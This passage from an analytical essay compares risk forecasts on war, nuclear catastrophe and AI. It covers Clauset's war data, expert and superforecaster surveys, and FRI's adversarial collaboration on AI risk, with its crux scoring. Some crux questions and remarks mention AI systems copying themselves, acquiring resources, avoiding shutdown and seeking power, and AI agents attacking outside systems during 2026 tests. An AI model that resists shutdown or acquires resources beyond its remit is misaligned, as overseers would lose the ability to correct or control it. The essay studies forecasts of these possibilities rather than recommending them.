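Conventional wars provide a much longer record. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) examines whether the relative peace since 1945 shows that large wars have become less likely. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) sets out the method. The data cover 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Clauset defines "large" wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

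To test whether this fall could be due to chance, Clauset simulated many histories, keeping the dates of all 95 wars but drawing the size of each at random from the historical sizes. In 62% of the simulations, at least 64 years passed with five or fewer large wars, so a peace like the recent one would not be unusual even if nothing had changed.

That test allows the quiet stretch to fall anywhere in the record, but someone who believes that nuclear weapons changed the world has a reason to look at the recent period in particular. At the average rate for the whole record, about 8.5 large wars would be expected from 1940 to 2003, and the chance of five or fewer is about 15%. This is stronger evidence of a change than the 62% figure, but it is still weak.

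Clauset estimates that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years after 2003 to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says that a model with more information about who fights and why might need less time. The record is therefore too short to reveal a moderate change. Clauset accepts that a moderate change may have occurred, but not a dramatic one.

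If nothing has changed, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century, or about one in three by 2100. To estimate the risk of nuclear use in such a war, an analyst must multiply this by the chance that the war would go nuclear. An analyst who puts that chance at 10% gets a 3% risk by 2100, while one who puts it at 50% gets 17%. The two centuries of data contain only one war in which anyone used nuclear weapons, and only one side in that war had them.

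### Asking the experts

In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of specialists on weapons proliferation and national security. *Lugar Report on WMD Threats and Responses* (2005) gives an average estimate of 29%, and a median of 20%, for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. The announcement mentions 85 experts, while a later summary by the Forecasting Research Institute gives 79. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the survey's design pushed the answers up, because people tend to spread their answers across the options they are shown.

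No nuclear attack followed in the next ten years. This favours a forecaster who had said 1% over one who had said 20% by only about 1.2 to 1, so such a survey can look alarmist in hindsight without having been clearly wrong.

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network. They defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years. The table gives the estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2045.

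| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of five, but even the middle half of the estimates within each group spans a factor of 15 or more. Both groups knew that nobody had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Participants with low estimates cited this, deterrence and rational leaders. Those with high estimates cited current conflicts, new weapons and weaker arms control, which are reasons the future might not resemble the record.

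The superforecasters' 1% is surprisingly low compared with the 2022 tournament, where a different group of superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance of a nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. That death toll is about 80 times as high, so the 2022 estimate should be the lower of the two. The 2022 forecast covered five more years, but that explains only part of the difference. The rest shows how much a median can depend on who answers and how the question is worded.

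Forecasters can disagree far more about a specific scenario. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

In late 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists. According to Interez's *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036*, 78.5% of them expected no nuclear use by 2036. That figure is the share of respondents who gave this answer, not the probability of no nuclear use, since someone who sees a 30% chance of nuclear use would also expect none.

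### Agreement on what would help

The experts and superforecasters in Williams and colleagues' study agreed more about what would change the risk than about how large it is. The median expert thought a conflict between Russia and the United States with 500 deaths would multiply the risk by 3.1, and the median superforecaster said 2.8. The two groups also did not differ significantly on whether deterrence is fragile or robust.

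They gave similar rankings to six policies as well. The table shows the median reduction in the risk of catastrophe that each group expected.

| Policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Reviews by each state of how its weapons could be launched by mistake | 20% | 10% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% |
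| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban treaty | 10% | 5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

Governments could therefore make the communications network their first priority without settling whose estimate is right. They would still need to settle that to decide how much to spend, because halving a 5% risk removes 2.5 percentage points, while cutting a 1% risk by 42% removes about 0.4.

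### Consequences and likelihood

Governments measured the blast, heat and radiation of nuclear weapons in many tests, and they know roughly how many weapons exist. IPS Noticias' *Potencias nucleares modernizan sus arsenales ante creciente tensión militar* (2026) reports an estimate by SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, of 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. If each warhead used on a city killed 100,000 people, 100 warheads, or about 5% of those on high alert, would kill 10 million, enough for the catastrophe in Williams and colleagues' survey. Analysts who agree on the number of weapons used and their targets should be able to reach similar estimates of the immediate deaths.

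Experts may disagree about the number of strikes or their targets. Some participants in the survey thought that 10 million deaths would require an extensive attack on major cities, which they considered unlikely even if a nuclear war began. Forecasts of the total death toll also depend on how severe a nuclear winter would be and how governments would respond, and no nuclear test has measured either.

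In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability for a nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe, as for engineered pandemics, implies that the experts gave a catastrophe about a 1 in 15 chance of ending in extinction and the superforecasters about 1 in 54, a 3.6-fold difference. These rough figures suggest that, despite knowledge of weapons effects, the groups were no closer on the worst consequences of nuclear war than on its likelihood.

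## Adversarial collaboration on AI risk: finding the disagreement without closing it

Experts and superforecasters agreed more about what would change the risk of nuclear war than about how large it was. In April and May 2023, FRI looked for similar common ground on AI by bringing together 11 people who were very worried about it and 11 who were not. It asked them to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of AI risk by 2100.

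*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to design a test of their dispute. Each side has to describe the other's position fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change its mind. A peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

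### Eight weeks of debate

In the 2022 tournament, all 11 sceptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected each to put that chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the concerned participants. Because FRI chose people from opposite ends of the debate, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart AI experts are in general.

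The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Both groups debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions.

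The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
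| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170, and the debate caused only part of that drop. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six were responding to the attention AI risk had begun to get from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a historical record, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

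### How to score a crux

A good crux needs an answer that is hard to predict and that would change someone's estimate of the larger risk. FRI's first score, the value of information, combines the two. Let C be the event in the crux question and U the existential catastrophe. A consistent forecaster's estimates satisfy

P(U) = P(C) · P(U | C) + P(not C) · P(U | not C).

FRI asked participants for P(C) and P(U | C), then used this equation to calculate P(U | not C). The scores in the report match a standard formula based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a forecaster is:

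H(p) = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 50%. The value of information is the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to reduce it:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) · H(P(U | C)) − P(not C) · H(P(U | not C)).

The highest possible value is H(P(U)), which a forecaster would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. FRI also expressed each score as a percentage of this maximum.

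The table applies this to a concerned participant and a sceptic, whom FRI called Yael and Blake. The crux question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) |
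|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 31.5% | 15% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 19.4% | 0.196% |
| Value of information, as a share of the maximum | 1.4% | 0.01% |

FRI's second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. Yael and Blake start 22.7 percentage points apart. A positive answer would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. A negative answer would narrow it to 19.2 points. FRI averaged the two outcomes using a 22% probability of a positive answer, a compromise between Yael's and Blake's estimates. The average gap is then 21.7 points, about 1 point less than at the start. On the logarithmic scale FRI used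 for its scores, the reduction is 5.35%.

Yael should not expect any convergence. At her own 31.5% probability for the dangerous abilities, the average gap is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster never expects her estimate to move in a particular direction. At Blake's 15%, the average gap is 20.9 points. The predicted convergence therefore depends on the dangerous abilities being less likely than Yael thinks.

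### The best and worst cruxes

FRI calculated the value of discrimination for all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The table shows the median for some of the highest-scoring questions and two of the lowest. A negative figure means the answer is expected to increase disagreement.

| Question, for 2030 unless stated | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 5.4% |
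| A robot run by AI can assemble a complicated model car | 2.8% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 2.1% |
| A developer tries to disable its own AI after it seeks power | 2.0% |
| The computing power needed for a leading benchmark result falls 100-fold in a month | 1.4% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in one year, by 2070 | −5.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | −10.3% |

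The question about evaluators was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both the short and longer versions of the forecast. Unlike most sceptics, Blake barely reacted to it. If the answer was positive, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1% and the median concerned participant's would be 25%, so the ratio between the groups would fall from 250 to 25. But the median sceptic gave a positive answer only a 1% chance. FRI expected most of the convergence to come from a negative answer, which would lower the concerned group's median to about 23%.

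The question could be answered positively at any time but cannot be answered negatively before the end of 2030. In 2026 AI agents attacked outside computer systems during tests, which makes a positive answer more plausible but does not settle the question, because an evaluator would have to find all three abilities. Most of the convergence FRI predicted is therefore at least four years away, and it depends on there being no positive answer before then.

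The worst crux in the table was whether at least three of five AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs at all. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves (for the sceptics, other superforecasters) would change their minds. FRI thinks participants mostly treated such a change as a sign of new evidence rather than as something to imitate. Even so, both groups would learn much less if the other side changed its mind.

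Participants also disagreed about how likely rapid economic growth was and how it would affect the risk. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of a year with over 15% growth by 2070 was 43%, compared with 2% for the sceptics, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. When FRI asked how such growth would affect the risk, ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four saw no effect. Some thought the growth would be evidence that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would be evidence that dangerous AI was close.

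Some commonly debated topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate of the risk if US growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if a law required companies to test AI before release.

The low scores of the 2030 questions partly follow from the sceptics' starting point. If someone who puts the risk at 0.1% had more than a 10% chance of raising her estimate above 1%, her current estimate would already have to be above 0.1%. Near-term questions may also be too far from the real dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which came out of an adversarial collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, describes the same difficulty. Researchers who insist on a test for which every theory makes a prediction may end up testing a peripheral prediction.

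The conditional forecasts are also shaky. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two incidents. After about an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. In the longer version, one participant gave 90% and another 6%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of policy. With only 22 participants, most of the differences between the cruxes' scores could be due to chance.

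### Did they understand each other?

FRI tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that participants in the earlier tournament had not engaged properly, lacked expertise or had not understood the opposing arguments. The new project gave participants far more time and brought in specialists whom the worried side respected, but it still produced little convergence. In a final survey, each group could list most of the other's main arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation.

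Summarising an argument is an easier test than understanding why someone finds it convincing. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary spotted a significant omission in the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position. It left out that group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Only the sceptics had a reading list and sessions with specialists, so the project was a more thorough test of whether they would change their minds after studying the other side's case than of whether the concerned group would.

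The second explanation was that the groups disagreed about what would happen by 2030. They gave different probabilities for many of the crux questions, but the small scores show that settling any one question would remove little of the disagreement. FRI did not ask what would happen if several questions had surprising answers, so the combined effect could be larger.

### A disagreement about timing

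The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the longer term, has more support. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100; the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen.

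The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, and that machines would take longer to master physical work. They gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned participants replied that AI could speed up its own development and act through people and computer networks without robots.

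At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

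(The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because each row is a separate median.)

The totals of 40% and 30% are close, and FRI concludes that much of the dispute is about timing. But widening the definition of a bad outcome matters at least as much. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was only 4.6 times as high, and extending the deadline by more than 900 years reduces the ratio to 1.3. In percentage points, however, the wider definition increases the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer deadline then cuts it to 10.

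The sceptics thought AI was much more likely to make life miserable than to kill everyone. They put the chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100 at 4%, slightly higher than the concerned group's 2%. The possibility that some people would survive a mass killing by AI explains only part of the groups' disagreement about extinction. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100 was still 32%, compared with 1% for the sceptics.

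### Which claim is extraordinary?

The fourth explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. Everyone agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics started from the fact that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups relied on historical precedent, so the dispute was partly about which reference class to use.

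One concerned participant noticed that sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group listed the things that must go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 25% chance, the risk is about 0.1%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 95% chance, the risk is about 23%. The steps and probabilities are invented, but the results are close to the groups' initial median estimates. No record of past cases shows which list is more realistic, or whether the steps are independent.

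The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. In the comments under FRI's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned group relies on such arguments because it is predicting a break with precedent, while a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another replied that this does not make the arguments more reliable. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, he wrote, and one that fails to move a group of proven forecasters is probably not good enough. This is a fair point, but superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

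Rosenberg and colleagues do not claim to know why people prefer one way of reasoning to the other. They suggest training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. Their evidence for a general difference in worldview comes mostly from participants' comments on AI, and someone who trusts a long argument about AI might reject an equally long one about nanotechnology. *Why They Disagree*, a study of opinions about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, divides disagreements more precisely, into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. By that division, Rosenberg's participants had a factual disagreement about whether rapid growth would occur and a causal one about what it would lead to. New data could settle the factual disagreement by 2070 and still leave the causal one open.

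### When opponents can run the test

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues worked with researchers on opposing sides of a dispute about how much members of a minority stand out to observers. Opponents on a question like this can agree on an experiment, recruit volunteers and have results within months. But no experiment can show whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so FRI's participants had to look for indirect signs and then wait until 2030 for the answers.

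Even scientists who can run experiments often keep their theories after an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of people who had taken part in one. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the last group had learned when each side's theory held, which is useful progress even if neither side gave up its theory. The small changes in belief in FRI's project are therefore not clear evidence that people are unusually stubborn about AI.

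People who know less about AI risk seem easier to persuade. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered matching surveys before and after the event. They chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

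| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median answer rose from the 40 to 60% range to the 60 to 80% range. Before the talk, people's familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with their estimates, so lower starting estimates alone do not explain why the newcomers moved more. A likelier reason is that the newcomers had not heard the arguments before, while experts had already taken them into account. The expert result is very weak on its own because it depends on two out of ten people lowering their estimates.

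The study also has larger problems. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker was one of the study's two researchers, so he was measuring his own effect. The second survey came straight after the event, when some people may have felt pressure to agree, so it cannot show whether the changes lasted. About 61% of the audience did not change their answers.

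The newcomers' estimates rose after about an hour, whereas the sceptics' estimates in FRI's project hardly changed after a median of 80 hours. The audiences and questions were too different for a direct comparison, but both results are consistent with an argument having the most effect the first time someone hears it. The newcomers also became more confident, although the talk gave them arguments about a future event rather than a record of past ones.

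## What researchers and forecasters are rewarded for

People who debate AI risk rarely change their minds, perhaps partly because they lose nothing by being wrong. Forecasters usually earn money or reputation when their forecasts turn out to be right, but most of them will be dead before anyone can check a forecast about 2100. Researchers' salaries may also depend on how dangerous other people think AI is. Payment for forecasts is easier to study than career incentives because organisers can vary it in an experiment.

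### Why an ordinary score fails

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The score normally rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is p but reports q makes her expected score worse by (q − p)².

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. If humanity survives, those forecasts will score 0.0009 and 0.000014. If an organiser offered a $1,000 prize and deducted $1,000 times the score, the prizes for the two forecasts would differ by 89 cents.

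Survival would also be very weak evidence about who was right. It favours the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Reaching a ratio of 10 to 1 would take 87 independent results of that strength.

A more serious problem is that forecasters can collect a prize only if humanity survives, and in that case the best score goes to whoever answered 0%. Someone who believes the risk is 3% but cares only about the money should therefore answer 0%. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed the tournament, readers raised a similar objection, that nobody wins congratulations or a trophy for predicting the end of the world.

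### What the tournament paid for

FRI largely avoided this problem by not paying for accurate forecasts of extinction. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, explains that the prizes for accuracy covered questions about 2024 and 2030, including possible steps towards a catastrophe, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. Hadshar reports that FRI used reciprocal scoring for later dates. Participants gave their own forecasts and were scored on their predictions of what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

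A participant therefore had no direct financial reason to lower or raise her estimate of extinction, and little financial reason to work hard on it, except where the work helped her to predict or persuade other people. In reply to the readers' objection, Astral Codex Ten says that the tournament mostly asked people with good records for their honest impressions, and that at some point one has to trust them. This is a good answer to the charge that money pushed the superforecasters towards zero. Habit could still have done so, because someone who has spent years in tournaments may have learned that low probabilities for dramatic events usually score well.

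### Guessing what other forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version of the method, which rewards each forecaster for coming close to the median forecast of a separate team. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the intuition that if all the teams expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

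The method could also reward laziness. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable once all three have chosen it, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same number, they have to do it too in order to win.

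The assumption that serious work leads forecasters to the same number is doubtful for AI risk. In FRI's debate between sceptics and concerned participants, people who had studied the question for weeks still gave estimates more than a hundredfold apart. A forecaster who wants to match a careful colleague's estimate must therefore also guess whether that colleague is sceptical or concerned.

Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. Her best answer is a weighted average,

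f = (α · T + π · M) / (α + π),

where T is her own estimate of the truth, M is what she expects the others to say on average, and α and π are the weights she gives to the truth and the prize. In their model, everyone receives unbiased information, so T and M are equal and she reports what she believes. But suppose she thinks the chance of extinction is 3% and expects the others to say 0.4%. With equal weights, she answers 1.7%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she answers 0.66%. A larger prize would then bring forecasts together by making them less honest.

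The paper mainly guards against this by choosing forecasters with strong records, so that nobody has much reason to expect the others to be biased. It also recommends large teams, in case one person knows something the others don't. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. However, the reward depends on that team's median, which barely moves unless whoever finds the article persuades many teammates, and four months of argument in the 2022 tournament persuaded hardly anyone.

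### Testing the method on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. One group competed on accuracy, and another on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A lottery decided the winners in the third. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the lottery group's average. Lower numbers mean smaller errors.

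| What won the prize | Error in the central forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Rewarding people for matching a skilled panel, rather than for accuracy, made no statistically significant difference on the central forecast. Matching did slightly worse across the whole range, which included each person's high and low estimates. The two groups spent about the same time on the survey. This is good evidence that people try about as hard to match a skilled panel as to be right. But a skilled panel will usually be close to the truth about temperatures a few weeks ahead, so predicting its forecast was nearly the same task as predicting the outcome. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the panel is badly wrong.

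A second study in the paper suggests that forecasters can agree on how policies rank without accurately predicting the number of deaths. In 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 with and without various policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast of deaths without any new policy was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The real figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021.

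In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, by an average of 15%. That distortion is small, but it could be much larger for AI, because these teams worked from the same published models and had little reason to expect disagreement.

### When nobody will check the forecast

In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were freer to look for confirming evidence because they faced less risk of embarrassment. An economist who predicts next year's inflation has a reason to look for flaws in her forecast because she will soon have to face the real figure, but nobody will ever confront her about a forecast for 2100. As evidence, Karger and colleagues note that the strongly concerned participants made extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated how concerned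 other people were.

Both findings have other possible explanations. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2050 should give unremarkable forecasts for 2030 and alarming ones for 2100, even if she has weighed the evidence carefully. She may also overestimate other people's concern because her friends and colleagues share hers.

The medians that Hadshar reports for extinction from AI allow a rough check.

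| Deadline | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.07 | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.62 | 8 |

If disagreement grows as feedback becomes more distant, the gap between forecasts should be wider for later deadlines. It is wider in percentage points, but the ratio between the forecasts falls by a factor of 25, so the pattern depends on which measure is used. The falling ratio doesn't refute the explanation, because even the nearest deadline provides no real feedback. Survival in 2030 will not discredit a forecast of 0.02%.

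Distant feedback should also affect sceptics, since a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can ignore contrary evidence as safely as one who puts it at 25%. The two findings, however, concern only the worried side. One participant, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, suspected both groups of bias and wondered whether dividing people into experts and superforecasters had given them team identities that made them stubborn. A better test would track the same people's forecasts as a deadline approaches. If the prospect of feedback matters, those forecasts should become more moderate before any new evidence arrives.

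### Companies, donors and careers

A company that sells AI has a reason to play the risk down, because alarm can put off customers and lead to strict laws. It also has a reason to play the risk up, since a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, and a large company can afford safety rules that would ruin a small competitor. A safety organisation needs donors to think the problem is serious but solvable. An academic who studies a different harm from AI competes with safety researchers for attention. Because these motives conflict, knowing who pays someone isn't enough to predict which way their estimate is biased.

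People can support safety funding without benefiting from it. FRI asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI. Most superforecasters presumably had no job in AI safety to protect, and they thought extinction from AI was unlikely. However, when FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending on any of the risks, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first in the final survey.

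Safety researchers can be more worried than their colleagues because worried people are more likely to enter the field, even if no employer changes anyone's mind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI graduates think the risk is high. If 20% of them and 1% of the others go into safety work, the field gains 20 people who are worried and nine who are not. About 69% of its new researchers are then worried, compared with 10% of all the graduates.

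### A survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares the views of people with different kinds of jobs. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for three of them.

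| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers in the survey disagreed with everyone else about how serious the risks are, but their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. Most had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The industry averages fit a group of 14 and differ from the academic ones by little more than chance would produce. Industry respondents were also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, the opposite of what we would expect if commercial interest alone explained their answers.

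Field describes two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, thinks the risks are overstated and prefers to build advanced AI sooner. The other expects advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and wants more caution. The camps are correlations between answers rather than separate groups of people. In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with a statement from each camp.

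Field also finds that people who know less about AI safety are less worried. Of his respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who were more familiar with the idea tended to be less inclined to believe that the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

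That is possible, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry could also lead people to read about AI safety. Safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried, probably contribute to the correlation too. In the one test of cause in Field's survey, each participant read a short passage chosen at random from four, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

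The survey therefore gives little sign that working in industry makes people less worried. It also cannot show whether safety jobs make people more worried or attract those who already are. Respondents rated their agreement with statements and did not give probabilities. Asking the same people for a probability before and after they change jobs would be much more informative, especially if some moved from safety work to industry and others the opposite way.

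### Pessimism about everything

The correlation between participants' estimates for AI, nuclear war and pandemics counts against explanations based on AI salaries, since a job in AI safety gives nobody a financial reason to exaggerate the risk of nuclear war. Clancy's report shows a similar pattern within biology, where the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters even about natural pandemics, for which there are centuries of data. The experts put the chance that a natural pandemic would kill over 1% of humanity by 2050 at 5%, about three times the superforecasters' 1.69%. For an engineered pandemic, they said 8%, about five times the superforecasters' 1.5%.

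People who think the world is fragile may be drawn to the study of catastrophes. A donor who cares about every kind of catastrophe could also reward pessimism about all of them, and some people may give higher percentages than others whatever the question. The correlation fits all three explanations. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts may be biased towards seeing too much risk, or the superforecasters may know too little about the subject.

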